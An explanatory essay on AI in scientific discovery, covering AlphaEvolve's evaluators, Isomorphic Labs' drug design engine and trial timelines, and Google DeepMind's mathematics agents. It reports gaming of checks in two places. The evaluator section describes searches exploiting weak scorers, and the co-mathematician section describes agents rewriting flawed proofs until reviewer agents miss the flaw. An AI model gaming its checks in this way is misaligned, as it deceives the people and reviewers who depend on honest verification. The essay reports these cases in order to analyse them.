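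AlphaEvolve can do almost nothing to change the problem it is given. If a user asks it to fit seven pennies around one, it will keep reducing the penalty until the user stops it or the computing budget runs out. It can't switch to proving that only six fit. In 11 dimensions, mathematicians have proved that the kissing number is at most 868. Georgiev and colleagues had no way to use AlphaEvolve to lower that limit, and finding a better arrangement would not lower it.

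Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Large-Scale Autonomous Discovery of Kissing Number Constructions* that open-ended research requires more than this kind of search. A computer search starts from a fixed description of the problem, such as a list of coordinates, while a mathematician may have to change the description or pose a new problem along the way. In Google DeepMind's study, the 11 mathematicians did much of that work between experiments.

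### What makes an evaluator usable

An evaluator has to be fast because each improvement builds on earlier ones. The program that found the 48-multiplication method came from 15 successive changes. More computers can test more programs at once, but they can't test changes to a program that doesn't exist yet. Novikov and colleagues say AlphaEvolve can spend around 100 hours of computing on each candidate if many machines share the work.

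The evaluator also has to use little compute, because most candidates fail. It must be hard to exploit too, because the search can find ways of scoring well that its designers never considered. EinsteinArena's organizers had to keep strengthening their evaluators after the site opened. For the kissing number, they eventually used 80-digit arithmetic because ordinary computer arithmetic could not reliably distinguish a valid arrangement from one with a tiny overlap.

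*Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (Gorantala, Tong and colleagues, 2026) shows how many safeguards a simple goal can need. The researchers wanted faster code for a form of encryption that lets computers calculate with data without decrypting it. Speed is easy to measure, but a program could become faster by skipping part of the calculation or weakening the encryption. Their evaluator therefore rejects programs that give wrong answers on test data or fall below a standard level of security, then times the rest on real chips. Within 24 hours AlphaEvolve had cut the time for one important operation from 10 milliseconds to 4. A programmer still reviews the winning code before anyone uses it, because no automatic method can yet confirm that the new code always does the same thing as the old.

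### Why "cures this disease" has no evaluator

To score a drug on whether it cures leukemia, doctors would have to give it to patients and wait. If each round took only a year, 15 successive improvements would take 15 years, and human trials are often longer and very expensive. The search would also have to try many bad candidates, which is harmless when they are arrangements of spheres, but doctors can't give patients thousands of drugs that are mostly useless or poisonous.

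Even defining a cure is difficult. If the score is the share of patients with no detectable cancer after six months, drugs that only delay a relapse will also score well. Waiting five years would measure cures more accurately but make the evaluator even slower.

A simulator could in principle replace patients in drug tests, as a simulator replaced Google's data centers during the search for a scheduling formula. Google had detailed records of those machines and could test the formula on them. But nobody has a simulation of the human body accurate enough to predict whether a drug will cure a disease. The virtual cell that Hassabis hopes to build would be only a step toward such a simulation.

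Narrower biological measures are more promising. Google Cloud suggests that drug companies use AlphaEvolve to improve the software that simulates molecules. An evaluator could time each version of the software and check its output against a slower, trusted program. This would give chemists a better tool, but they would still have to find the drug.

An evaluator could also score molecules by how strongly a model predicts they will bind to a protein. This would be fast, but a search would favor molecules whose binding the model overestimates. Even AlphaFold 3 makes mistakes, as it did with cereblon. Errors in laboratory measurements are harder to exploit, and a robot could in principle return an IC50 for each new compound within days, which is slow by AlphaEvolve's standards but much faster than a clinical trial.

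Someone would still have to turn those measurements into a score. In the Co-Scientist tests, KIRA6 was 18 times as potent against KG-1a as against the control cells, and the ratios for the other leukemia lines were 1.25, 0.21 and 0.10. An evaluator that used only the best result would give KIRA6 a score of 18, and one that used the ordinary average would give it 4.9. The geometric average, the usual choice for ratios, would give it 0.83, which would make the drug slightly less potent against leukemia than against the control cells. The worst result would give it 0.10. Scoring by the best result might suit a drug for the few patients whose cancer resembles KG-1a, and scoring by the worst might suit a drug meant for everyone with the disease.

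## Isomorphic Labs and the path from a designed molecule to a cure

No program can evaluate whether a molecule will cure a disease, but a program can predict some of the properties a good drug needs, such as how strongly it binds to its target. Isomorphic Labs builds models that make these predictions and agents that use them to search for new molecules. Max Jaderberg, now the company's president, said in an April 2025 Sequoia Capital interview, *The Quest to ‘Solve All Diseases’ with AI*, that the company wanted "a very general drug design engine" it could use repeatedly, rather than a treatment for one particular disease.

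### The drug design engine

The company calls its system IsoDDE, short for Isomorphic Labs Drug Design Engine. In February, Isomorphic Labs (2026) published benchmark results comparing it mainly with AlphaFold 3, whose accuracy falls when a protein and a drug differ from its training examples. This is a serious weakness in drug research because the most valuable molecule is often unlike earlier ones.

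A benchmark called Runs N' Poses measures this weakness. On its hardest cases, IsoDDE placed the small molecule correctly about half the time, compared with about a quarter for AlphaFold 3, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *Isomorphic Labs raises $5bn for AI drug design as first trials approach* (2026). The gap was smaller for more familiar structures. Many newer drugs are based on antibodies, which are large proteins. In a test on 334 antibodies attached to their targets, IsoDDE made 2.3 times as many high-quality predictions as AlphaFold 3.

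Chemists also need to know how tightly a molecule binds. The best physics-based methods simulate the forces between atoms, which takes a lot of computing and requires an experimental structure. IsoDDE can beat these methods on public benchmarks without such a structure.

Another of the company's examples is cereblon, the protein whose open shape AlphaFold 3 got wrong. For 15 years biologists believed that drugs could act on cereblon mainly through one pocket, which thalidomide fits. A laboratory study in 2026 found a second pocket that stays closed until a molecule opens it. IsoDDE predicted the positions of both pockets from the amino-acid sequence alone. The company knew the answer when it chose this example, so it would be stronger evidence if IsoDDE predicted an unknown pocket and a laboratory then confirmed it.

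Scientists outside the company were impressed by IsoDDE but could not learn much about how it works. In Scientific American's *‘An AlphaFold 4’—scientists marvel at DeepMind drug spin-off’s exclusive new AI*, Mohammed AlQuraishi of Columbia University called it "a major advance" but complained that "we know nothing of the details". Diego del Alamo, a structural biologist at the drug company Takeda, pointed out that Isomorphic had sought drug companies' private data and that outsiders could not tell how much such data had helped. Gabriele Corso, who co-developed the open-source model Boltz-2, doubts that private data were essential, because his own team keeps improving its results without them. If he is right, companies' willingness to share their results may matter less for predicting how drugs bind than for predicting toxicity.

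Predictions help chemists judge a molecule they already have in mind. To find new ones, Isomorphic uses design agents, which Jaderberg described in an essay for the company's fifth anniversary. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元 reported on the essay very enthusiastically in *哈萨比斯嫡系交卷！AI用几天打穿10的60次方化学宇宙，制药业迎“iPhone时刻”* (2026). A drug designer specifies the target, how the drug should affect it, how selective the drug must be, and how well it must dissolve and pass into cells. The agent then searches for two to four days, trying many kinds of molecule at first and later concentrating on the most promising.

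These requirements often conflict. A change that makes a molecule more potent may also make it less soluble, so the agent looks for molecules on the Pareto frontier, where no property can improve without another getting worse. If molecule A is more potent than B and just as soluble, B is off the frontier and the designer can discard it. If A is more potent but B is more soluble, both remain candidates, and someone has to decide whether potency or solubility matters more for this disease.

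There are around 10^60 possible drug-like molecules, and a conventional screen tests between 100,000 and a billion. For one protein, "Target D", the essay compares the agent's designs with molecules that experts had taken three to five years to develop. 新智元 describes the designs as excellent starting points for further development. The search took a few days, but the designs still need more work before anyone can give them to a patient.

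### What the company's scientists decide

Two Isomorphic Labs job advertisements describe what the company expects of its scientists. *Research Leader / Senior Research Investigator (Computational Drug Design), London* asks for computational chemists who can identify and validate drug targets. Those who lead a program also supervise outside laboratories and take the program through its "go/no-go milestones", the points at which the company decides whether to continue.

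Medicinal chemists, who turn promising molecules into usable drugs, guide projects from the start toward the choice of a candidate for clinical trials. Isomorphic Labs' *Research Leader / Senior Scientist (Medicinal Drug Design), Cambridge, MA* adds that they "challenge and refine our algorithms". In the six steps, people choose the question, define success in the specification and judge the results, while the agent does most of the search. The job advertisements show how the company intends to work, and in practice a chemist under pressure may accept whatever the agent ranks first. But neither advertisement suggests that IsoDDE chooses diseases or abandons programs by itself.

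### Partners and money

Isomorphic designs drugs for itself and for larger companies. Its own programs are in cancer and immunology, and Fortune (2025) reported that it aims to license these drugs to others after early-stage trials. The licensees would then run the long and expensive late-stage trials.

Isomorphic Labs signed its first two partners, Eli Lilly and Novartis, in 2024. Lilly paid $45 million upfront and Novartis $37.5 million, and both will pay much more if the research succeeds. Novartis doubled its programs with the company to six in February 2025, presumably because its scientists liked what they had seen. Johnson & Johnson joined in January 2026.

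Merck became the fourth on November 19, 2026, with an agreement to look for small molecules against one cancer target. Morningstar's *Merck, Isomorphic Labs Enter Strategic Research Collaboration* (2026) says that Isomorphic delivers molecular designs, while Merck supplies data for the engine and handles laboratory work, clinical trials, manufacturing and sales. The Dutch news site WATTBA reports in *Nobelprijswinnaar Hassabis wil met AI alle ziektes uitbannen* (2026) that Isomorphic receives an upfront payment, further payments at each stage, and a share of any sales, and that it can pay part of the development costs in return for a larger share.

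Isomorphic Labs has raised $7.7 billion in three announced rounds, including the $5 billion round that Taylor (2026) reported in *Isomorphic Labs raises $5B series C months after $2.1B round*. Hassabis says a drug normally costs billions to develop, so at that cost the money would pay for a handful of drugs. The investors are betting that IsoDDE will make drugs much cheaper to develop or much more likely to succeed.

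The company says in its funding announcement that it has "positive preclinical results" (from tests before any human trial) in both of its own disease areas and in its work with partners. MoveTheNeedle.news noted that the company disclosed neither the data nor which drug it would test first.

### The moving date of the first human trial

In January 2025 Hassabis told an audience at Davos that Isomorphic Labs would "hopefully have some AI-designed drugs in clinical trials" by the end of the year, and added, "That's the plan" (Bloomberg Law, *DeepMind’s Hassabis Sees AI-Designed Drug Trials This Year*, 2025). That July Colin Murdoch, then the company's president, still described human trials as the next milestone.

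Isomorphic Labs had not begun a clinical trial by the end of 2025. At Davos in January 2026, Hassabis said he expected the first trials by the end of that year, which Reuters' *Google-backed Isomorphic Labs delays clinical trial timeline* (2026) reported as a delay. In April, Jaderberg said human studies were near but gave no firm date, according to Mugglehead's *AI-designed drugs near human trials as AlphaFold enters clinical phase*.

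Quartz (2026) reports that Hassabis told Bloomberg in May that he "misspoke" in 2025 and had meant pre-clinical trials, which the company had begun. He would not name the drug or the disease. "Clinical" and "pre-clinical" are easy to confuse, but news organizations had reported the promise as one about human trials, and the correction came nearly 16 months later.

WATTBA reported that, as of November 24, 2026, Isomorphic had not tested a drug in people and Hassabis expected more news about the first trial in 2027. Five weeks remained to meet the end-of-2026 target. A delay of a year or two is common in drug research and is weak evidence about whether the drugs will work. It matters more for a ten-year forecast, because patients probably won't receive any of the company's drugs in the first two years.

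### From a target to an approved drug

Once a team has chosen a target, chemists look for molecules that act on it and improve the best ones until one is potent, selective and easy enough to make. Toxicologists then test this candidate in cells and animals, and the company asks regulators for permission to give it to people.

Clinical trials have three main phases. According to the US drug regulator, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), phase 1 usually involves 20 to 100 people and mainly tests safety and dosage. Phase 2 involves up to several hundred patients and checks for the first signs of benefit. Phase 3 tests the drug in 300 to 3,000 patients, normally against a placebo or an existing treatment. Regulators then review the evidence.

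*Clinical Development Success Rates and Contributing Factors* (2021), by BIO (the American biotechnology industry's trade association) and two data firms, gives average times and success rates for clinical development from 2011 to 2020.

| Stage | Average time | Share of drugs that move on |
|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 | 2.3 years | 52.0% |
| Phase 2 | 3.6 years | 28.9% |
| Phase 3 | 3.3 years | 57.8% |
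| Regulatory review | 1.3 years | 90.6% |
| All stages | 10.5 years | 7.9% |

Of 100 drugs that enter phase 1, 52 reach phase 2, 15 reach phase 3 and about eight are approved. The failure rate is highest in phase 2, when many drugs that people can tolerate turn out not to help them. Only 5.3% of cancer drugs that enter phase 1 are approved.

Wong, Siah and Lo (2019), in the peer-reviewed *Estimation of clinical trial success rates and related parameters*, put the overall success rate at 13.8% for trials from 2000 to 2015, using a different method of tracing drugs from one phase to the next. The FDA's rough figures for the three phases multiply to about 6 or 7%. The true average for recent drugs is probably in this range, and none of these estimates comes near one in five.

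### A drug designed in January 2027

Suppose a team writes a specification on January 1, 2027, and IsoDDE helps it finish designing a molecule in one month. If the team then needs a year to manufacture the drug, test it in animals and get permission for a trial, the first volunteer takes it in February 2028. If trials and review take the average 10.5 years, regulators approve the drug in August 2038.

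Hassabis's decade, counted from his *60 Minutes* interview, ends in April 2035. The drug is more than two and a half years late even if the deadline is moved to the end of that year. Fast design still helps a great deal, since approval would have come in 2042 if the design had taken four years instead of a month. But on the average schedule, a drug approved by the end of 2035 would have needed its first human dose by mid-2025, and Isomorphic had not tested any drug in people by then.

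Shorter trials change the result much more than faster design can, since design in this example takes only a month already.

| Trials and review take | Approval of the January 2027 drug | Latest start of design for approval by the end of 2035 |
|---|---|---|
| 10.5 years | August 2038 | Mid-2024 |
| 7 years | February 2035 | Late 2027 |
| 5 years | February 2033 | Late 2029 |
| 3 years | February 2031 | Late 2031 |

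The bottom row has a precedent in imatinib, a drug for chronic myeloid leukemia that went from its first patient in June 1998 to American approval in May 2001. Researchers knew which abnormal protein caused the disease, and doctors could see the drug's effect in blood tests within weeks. But most patients have to keep taking imatinib, so it usually controls the disease rather than curing it.

At a 7.9% success rate, a company needs about 13 candidates in phase 1 for each approval on average, since 1 divided by 0.079 is 12.7. If each candidate's chance is independent, all 13 will fail about one time in three, and the company would need 28 for a 90% chance of at least one approval. The following table shows results for other success rates.

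| Assumption | Chance of approval from phase 1 | Candidates per approval |
|---|---|---|
| Average for cancer drugs | 5.3% | 19 |
| Average for all drugs | 7.9% | 13 |
| No drug fails in phase 1 | 15.1% | 7 |
| No drug fails in phase 2 | 27.2% | 4 |
| Half of all candidates succeed | 50% | 2 |

A model that predicted toxicity well enough to eliminate phase 1 failures would roughly double the success rate. Eliminating phase 2 failures would more than triple it, but the model would have to predict whether changing the target helps the patient, which depends more on the disease than on the molecule.

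A higher success rate also saves time when it keeps a team from having to start again. On the average schedule, the January 2027 drug would finish phase 2 in early 2034. If it failed then, a replacement would have less than two years before the end of 2035. Companies that want to meet the deadline have to run several candidates in parallel from the start.

### How AI-designed drugs have done in people

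Other companies have been testing AI-designed drugs in people since 2020. In *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?*, Jayatunga and colleagues (2024) counted 24 AI-discovered molecules that had completed phase 1, of which 21 succeeded. Of the ten that had completed phase 2, four succeeded.

The first result is well above the usual 52% and suggests that AI helps companies pick molecules that people tolerate. The second is higher than BIO's 28.9%, but it is based on only four successes in ten drugs, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 12% to 74%. If both results held up and the later stages stayed at the average, about 18% of AI-discovered drugs would win approval, which would be a big improvement for the industry, though most would still fail.

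Which AI-designed drug is most advanced depends on what counts as AI. Nimbus Therapeutics designed zasocitinib, a pill for psoriasis, with software from the company Schrödinger that combines physics simulations with machine learning. In a phase 2 trial with 259 patients (Armstrong and colleagues, 2024), 67% of those on the highest dose had at least 75% less psoriasis after 12 weeks, compared with 6% on placebo. Takeda, which has since bought the drug, announced in December 2025 that it had also beaten placebo in phase 3.

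Zasocitinib is good evidence that computers can help design a better molecule, but weaker evidence that they can identify drug targets, because a drug against the same target was already on the market.

Rentosertib, from Insilico Medicine, is a better test of that, since AI helped choose the target as well as the molecule. It treats idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that gradually scars the lungs. Xu and colleagues (2025) gave 71 patients in China either the drug or a placebo for 12 weeks, and reported the results in *A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis*. The amount of air that patients could breathe out after a full breath rose by an average of 98.4 milliliters at the highest once-daily dose and fell by 20.3 milliliters in the placebo group.

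That group had only 18 patients and the placebo group 17, so chance could account for much of the difference. The trial mainly tested safety, and 12 weeks is short for a disease that develops over years. A larger, longer trial might confirm the benefit, but benefits seen in phase 2 often disappear in phase 3.

Some AI-assisted drug programs have also failed outright. After phase 1, Sumitomo Pharma dropped DSP-1181, a drug for obsessive-compulsive disorder that the press had hailed as the first AI-designed drug in a human trial. In 2023, BenevolentAI's eczema cream did not relieve patients' symptoms in a phase 2 trial. Recursion's software had matched REC-994, an old compound, with a rare disease of blood vessels in the brain, but the company ended work on it in 2025 after early signs of benefit did not last.

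No regulator had approved an AI-designed drug by late November 2026, according to WATTBA. The first one entered trials in 2020 and the average drug takes 10.5 years to be approved, so the lack of approvals is about what one would expect even if the drugs were excellent.

### The industry's doubts

Jeff Leiden, executive chairman of Vertex Pharmaceuticals, calls forecasts that AI will soon end major diseases "complete BS". Shrivastav's *AI To End Cancer, Alzheimer's & Heart Disease?* reports that Leiden said Vertex had evaluated about 50 AI companies on 10,000 drug compounds, and that none of the companies had independently produced a viable drug.

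This is a relevant test from someone who knows the business, but it is hard to weigh without knowing when Vertex ran it or which companies took part. "Independently" is also a stricter standard than Hassabis's prediction of cures "with the help of AI". A drug that chemists designed with IsoDDE would count toward his prediction even if the software could not have produced it alone.

Chris Boshoff of Pfizer has a milder view. He describes AI as spreading quietly through drug development, with no overnight revolution, according to Newsroom America's summary of a December 2026 MIT Technology Review report. The Information's *Why Scientists See AI Leaders as False Prophets* includes a doubter who likes Hassabis, the cardiologist Eric Topol, who studies AI in medicine and considers himself a Hassabis "superfan".

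The medical case against the forecast comes down to causes, trials and the sheer number of diseases.

### Nobody knows what causes many diseases

IsoDDE can design a drug for any protein that a chemist names, but even a perfectly designed drug won't treat a disease if it acts on the wrong protein. People still have to identify the right one, which can be difficult. For Alzheimer's disease, researchers have argued for decades about which changes in a patient's brain cause the damage and which result from it.

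Even knowing a disease's cause may not lead quickly to a treatment. Scientists found the gene behind cystic fibrosis in 1989. Leiden's company, Vertex, released the first drug that corrects the faulty protein in 2012, and it worked for only a small share of patients. Researchers spent much of that 23-year gap searching for suitable molecules, so an optimist can fairly say that IsoDDE would have shortened it.

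Optimists also have good evidence that better targets lead to more approvals. *Refining the impact of genetic evidence on clinical success* (Minikel et al., 2024) found that a drug was 2.6 times as likely to get from phase 1 to the market if human genetics linked its target to the disease. Multiplying the average success rate by 2.6 gives about 20%, or five candidates for each approval, though this is slightly too high because the average already includes some drugs with genetic support. AI could help by finding such genetic links in data from millions of people.

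Hassabis's longer-term answer is the virtual cell. If researchers could switch off each protein in a simulated cell and see what happened, they could test thousands of possible targets before making any drug. But the simulation would have to be right about diseases that scientists don't yet understand, and its builders would have few measurements to check it against. Isomorphic Labs seems to accept that this lack of understanding is a problem. It plans to spend part of its new money on studying how diseases work, and is looking for partners in that research.

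### Trials are slow because bodies are slow

Shrivastav reports that laboratory work, animal tests, human trials and regulatory review account for much of a 10-to-12-year development cycle. Faster computers do not shorten the wait to see whether a tumor returns or an aging brain declines. The main trial of lecanemab, an Alzheimer's drug that modestly slows the disease, followed each patient for 18 months, and a prevention trial in healthy people would take far longer.

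One reply is that regulators could move faster, and in 2025 the FDA announced vouchers meant to cut the review of some drugs to one or two months. Faster review alone has a limited effect on the worked example. Reviews take 1.3 years on average, so even if regulators approved the January 2027 drug on the day the application arrived, it would still reach the market too late, in April 2037.

Regulators could save more time by accepting earlier evidence. They judged HIV drugs by the amount of virus in the blood instead of waiting to count deaths, which worked because the amount of virus predicted survival well. In 2021 the FDA approved another Alzheimer's drug, aducanumab, because it cleared a protein called amyloid from the brain. Many experts doubted that it helped patients, and its maker discontinued it in 2024. Like a badly written evaluator, a substitute measure can give a high score to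 a drug that doesn't work, and patients may then take that drug.

The Covid-19 vaccines are the optimists' best example. Pfizer and BioNTech went from the first trial injection to emergency authorization in the United States in under eight months. Governments had promised to buy vaccines in advance, companies overlapped their trial phases, and tens of thousands of people volunteered. The virus was also spreading so fast that enough people in the placebo group fell ill within months to show clearly whether the vaccine worked. Money and urgency could speed up trials for many other diseases, but only an epidemic produces cases that quickly.

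Higher success rates would help indirectly, because a company that expected half its drugs to work could afford to prepare phase 3 while phase 2 was still running. A drug with a very large effect also needs fewer patients to prove that it works. If 90% of patients recover on a drug and 10% without it, a trial needs only a few dozen people, whereas a drug that raises recovery from 50% to 55% needs a few thousand. Trials of cures might be smaller and quicker than trials of today's drugs, although doctors would still have to wait to see whether the disease returned.

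### Thousands of diseases

Rare diseases alone number more than 7,000 by the usual American count, and most have no approved treatment. The FDA approves about 50 new drugs a year. If each drug cured a different rare disease, curing them all would take about 140 years. At ten times that rate, or 500 approvals a year, it would take about 14 years, from 2027 to 2041. That would require about 6,300 new candidates to enter trials each year at the average success rate, or 1,000 if half of them succeeded.

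One drug can treat several diseases, so this count may be too pessimistic. It also assumes that every drug needs its own full set of trials. In 2025, doctors in Philadelphia treated a baby, KJ Muldoon, for a rare and often fatal liver disorder with a gene-editing therapy made to correct his particular mutation. The team developed it in about six months. He could then eat more protein and needed less medication, though his doctors did not call him cured.

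The same method could in principle work for other mutations, with only the part that finds the faulty gene changing from patient to patient. Regulators might then approve the method once and ask for much less evidence for each new version. This suits disorders in which a single faulty gene causes damage in an organ the therapy can reach, such as the liver. It offers much less for schizophrenia or heart failure, where many genes each have a small effect and decades of a person's life also contribute.

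## Newer agents, and whether AI can now choose its own questions

A gene-editing therapy like KJ Muldoon's can start from a known mutation. For schizophrenia or heart failure, researchers still have to find the question that would lead to a treatment, and Hassabis has said since 2024 that AI can't find it for them. Google DeepMind's newer agents carry out more of a research project than Co-Scientist does. They have made the most progress in mathematics, where testing an idea doesn't require a laboratory or patients.

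### Aletheia and 700 open problems

Aletheia, which Google DeepMind introduced in early 2026, writes mathematical proofs using Gemini Deep Think, a version of Gemini that reasons at length before it answers. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) describes how the agent repeatedly generates a proof, checks it and corrects the faults it finds. Aletheia also searches the web for published theorems, which makes it less likely to cite one that doesn't exist. Because it writes its proofs in ordinary language, it has no equivalent of AlphaEvolve's evaluator, and its checks can miss mistakes.

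In its largest trial, the team ran Aletheia on 700 problems from a website that collects the questions of the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. Aletheia dealt with 13 of them, according to *From Solvers to Research* (2026). It produced solutions that seemed new for five and found previously published answers to the other eight. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that Aletheia solved four autonomously.

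Four out of 700 is 0.6%, and 13 out of 700 is 1.9%. Neither is quite a success rate, because people graded only some of the answers, and some of the ungraded ones may also have been right. *LeanMarathon* (2026) reports that 13 of 200 candidate solutions marked right or wrong, or 6.5%, were "meaningfully correct". People supplied the list of problems, graded the proofs and decided which results were new.

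They sometimes also had to decide what the problem was. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) describes the first Erdős problem that mathematicians recognized as solved autonomously by AI, using systems from other companies. The problem's wording on the website was vague, and nobody was sure what Erdős had meant. When a problem is loosely worded, an AI system can give a correct answer to a trivial version of it.

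Aletheia did much better on questions that mathematicians had prepared carefully. In February 2026, eleven mathematicians released ten lemmas (small results needed for larger proofs) from their current research. Most assessors accepted Aletheia's solutions to six, and an internal OpenAI model solved about five. Without human intervention, Aletheia also produced a paper on eigenweights, which are quantities from a branch of geometry, but its developers had set the task.

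### The AI co-mathematician

Google DeepMind's other mathematics agent keeps a person involved throughout. In *AI co-mathematician*, Zheng, von Glehn and colleagues (2026) argue that such systems should be "human-in-the-loop by default". They demonstrate theirs on a variant of the moving-sofa problem, which is to find the largest shape that can get around a corner in a corridor. The user wants to prove an upper limit on the shape's area, which AlphaEvolve can't do.

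A coordinator agent first asks the user which variant they care about and whether any upper limit will do, then drafts a research question and a set of goals. It waits for the user to approve them before assigning each goal to a separate team of agents. One team might review the literature while another writes code, and a third runs the search once the code is ready.

Reviewer agents check each team's report, and the team can't mark its work as finished until they all approve. If the search is too slow, the coordinator tells the user and asks for a better idea. The user can also step in at any time.

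Marc Lackenby, one of the first mathematicians to try the system, gave it an open question about finite groups. Mathematicians can define a group by a list of rules, and the question was whether every finite group has a list from which removing any one rule makes the group infinite. One team of agents tried to prove this and another tried to disprove it. A reviewer agent found a gap in the first proof. Lackenby read the rejected proof, saw what he called a "really, really clever proof strategy", and knew how to fill the gap. Every finite group turned out to have such a list.

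The system gave Lackenby a strategy he might not have had otherwise, but its proof would have failed without him. He also generalized the result and added examples before asking the agents for a final review. He thinks the system works best for someone who already knows the field.

Zheng and colleagues give no success rate for research like this. They describe three successful projects and say that other users found the system less effective. The system also solved 23 of the 48 problems (48%) in FrontierMath Tier 4, a very hard set from the research group Epoch AI, which was a record in May 2026. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the model it runs on, had solved 19%. Part of the gain may come from extra computing, since the agents had up to 48 hours for each problem and could call the model as often as they needed.

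For this test, the developers removed the opening conversation and gave the system one fixed goal, to solve the problem. The 48% therefore measures how well the system answers questions, not how well it helps a mathematician choose them.

The agents have also developed a form of reward hacking. When a team can't repair a flaw in a proof, it may keep rewriting the proof until the reviewers no longer notice the flaw. In other cases the agents and reviewers disagree endlessly, and the reasoning gets worse with each round. Zheng and colleagues think current models are much worse than people at deciding what to do when a project runs into unexpected trouble, which is a large part of the sixth step of research.

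But the agents do revise questions. In Lackenby's project, a team that had failed to disprove the original statement ended its first attempt by proposing a sharper conjecture. Gergely Bérczi, another early user, gave the agents a conjecture about a sequence of numbers, and they found that it was false in the two smallest cases. They restricted it to larger cases and produced a proof, which mathematicians were still checking when the paper appeared. Hassabis's statement that AI can't come up with a new conjecture is too strong if small conjectures like these count.

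### Gemini for Science

Google has also turned its older systems into tools for more scientists. *Gemini for Science* is a set of experimental tools that includes Hypothesis Generation, based on Co-Scientist, and Computational Discovery, based on AlphaEvolve and a system called Empirical Research Assistance. Google DeepMind announced in May 2026 that individual researchers could register for Hypothesis Generation.

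Hypothesis Generation works with the researcher to define the problem before its agents propose anything. Computational Discovery writes and scores thousands of variations of a program in parallel. Google Research's *A New Era of Discovery* (2026) says this would take months by hand. These tools let more people search for ideas and programs, but people still choose the topic.

The largest planned increase in autonomy would come from connecting Co-Scientist to automated laboratories. If its developers succeed, the results could return to the agents that proposed the experiments, and the system would carry out the fifth step and much of the sixth. It could test hundreds of ideas about leukemia without evaluating whether leukemia was the right disease to study.

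### Four abilities that "asking questions" can mean

Whether AI can do original science depends on which of four abilities one has in mind. Leukemia research has an example of each.

- **Solving a stated problem:** finding a molecule that binds to a protein chosen by somebody else.
- **Inventing a new construction to solve it:** designing a kind of molecule that no chemist has used before.
- **Proposing a hypothesis within a given goal:** suggesting that leukemia cells need the enzyme IRE1α to survive.
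- **Choosing a question worth asking:** wondering whether doctors could make leukemia cells mature into normal ones instead of killing them.

Researchers did ask that last question, and it led to the modern treatment that cures most patients with one form of leukemia. A system given the goal "find a drug that kills leukemia cells" would probably have scored the successful drug badly.

### The proofs of 2026

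AI can now solve some of the hardest problems mathematicians have posed. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, which limits how far the number of primes can stray from a standard estimate. Mathematicians had been trying to prove it for more than 160 years (Yates, 2026, *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*).

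The proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Independent mathematicians confirmed the proof the next day with several checking programs, according to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026).

MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) summarizes Alpöge's account, in which he guided the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument. Alpöge did not publish an ordinary paper explaining the proof. This makes the next step harder for people, because mathematicians often get new questions from understanding why an old one had the answer it did.

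Three months earlier, such a proof had seemed a long way off. In August, Claude improved a bound concerning the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, which is central to the hypothesis, from 41.6% to 67.2%. Anthropic wrote that it did not expect the same techniques to prove the hypothesis. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem* said the problem was no closer to a solution. Both statements may have been right about the method, but anyone who took them to mean that a proof was far off was soon wrong. Claims about what AI can't do in biology could become outdated just as quickly.

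AI has also helped produce new mathematical constructions. A Hadamard matrix is a square grid of 1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half their positions. Mathematicians believe that one exists for every size divisible by four, but since 2005 the smallest size without a known example had been 668. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* reports that in August 2026 Alpöge and two colleagues announced examples, found with Claude's help, for all twelve missing sizes below 2,000. Anyone can check the 668 grid by comparing its 222,778 pairs of rows.

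OpenAI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, released in October, is a more impressive example. The conjecture, which the computer scientist Subhash Khot posed in 2002, implies that for many problems it is extremely hard to compute an approximate answer even slightly better than the standard one. Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026) reports that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, thinks the proof uses a completely new construction. This is hard to reconcile with the view that AI only averages what people already know.

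People had posed all these problems, however. Hassabis told Manyika that solving a hard problem is impressive but that posing one like Riemann's is much harder. His example was still unsolved then. It has since been solved, sooner than most people expected, but that doesn't change his comparison. In the same conversation, they discuss AI "assisting us in coming up with new conjectures", which is a smaller role than posing them on its own.

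### The disputed enzyme discovery

In biology, an AI system may have found something nobody had asked about. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a previously unknown enzyme system in the DNA of bacteriophages. It resembles CRISPR, the bacterial defense system that scientists adapted for gene editing. Constantin (2026) reports in *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* that one agent noticed repeated stretches of DNA by eye.

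Scientific questions often begin when someone notices something odd. Biologists first described CRISPR's repeats in 1987, and 20 years passed before an experiment showed that they help bacteria resist viruses. If an agent noticed the new repeats without any hint, it came close to raising its own question about what they are for. As of early October, nobody knew what the new repeats do.

People disagree about how much help the agents had. The News International's *Anthropic reveals how Claude AI helped discover novel CRISPR-like enzyme* (2026) says they worked with "high-level human direction". Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, said the discovery was "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work his team had shared with Claude. He didn't accuse Anthropic of deliberate copying. *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking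 controversy* (Hunt, 2026) reports that he thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than the company suggested.

Anthropic denies that the Copenhagen work could have reached the agents. In a New York Times report on the dispute, carried by the Irish Times as *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), the company said that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team can't read them. This addresses the worry about a leak better than Mestre's main suspicion, because a scientist who told the agents to look for repeats near unfamiliar enzymes would have supplied most of the question even without knowing about the Copenhagen work.

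The agents' full instructions and logs would show whether anyone had done so. Until outsiders can examine them, the discovery is good evidence that agents can form hypotheses within a broad goal, but weak evidence that they can choose what to investigate.

### Research taste

Scientists call the ability to pick promising problems "taste". Several groups have tried to measure it in AI. *rTaste* (2026) tests agents' judgment early in a project. In *TASTE* (2026), Baig, Joren and Benton showed language models 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research and asked which was better. The best model agreed with experts 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and the paper's estimate of 77% for a human.

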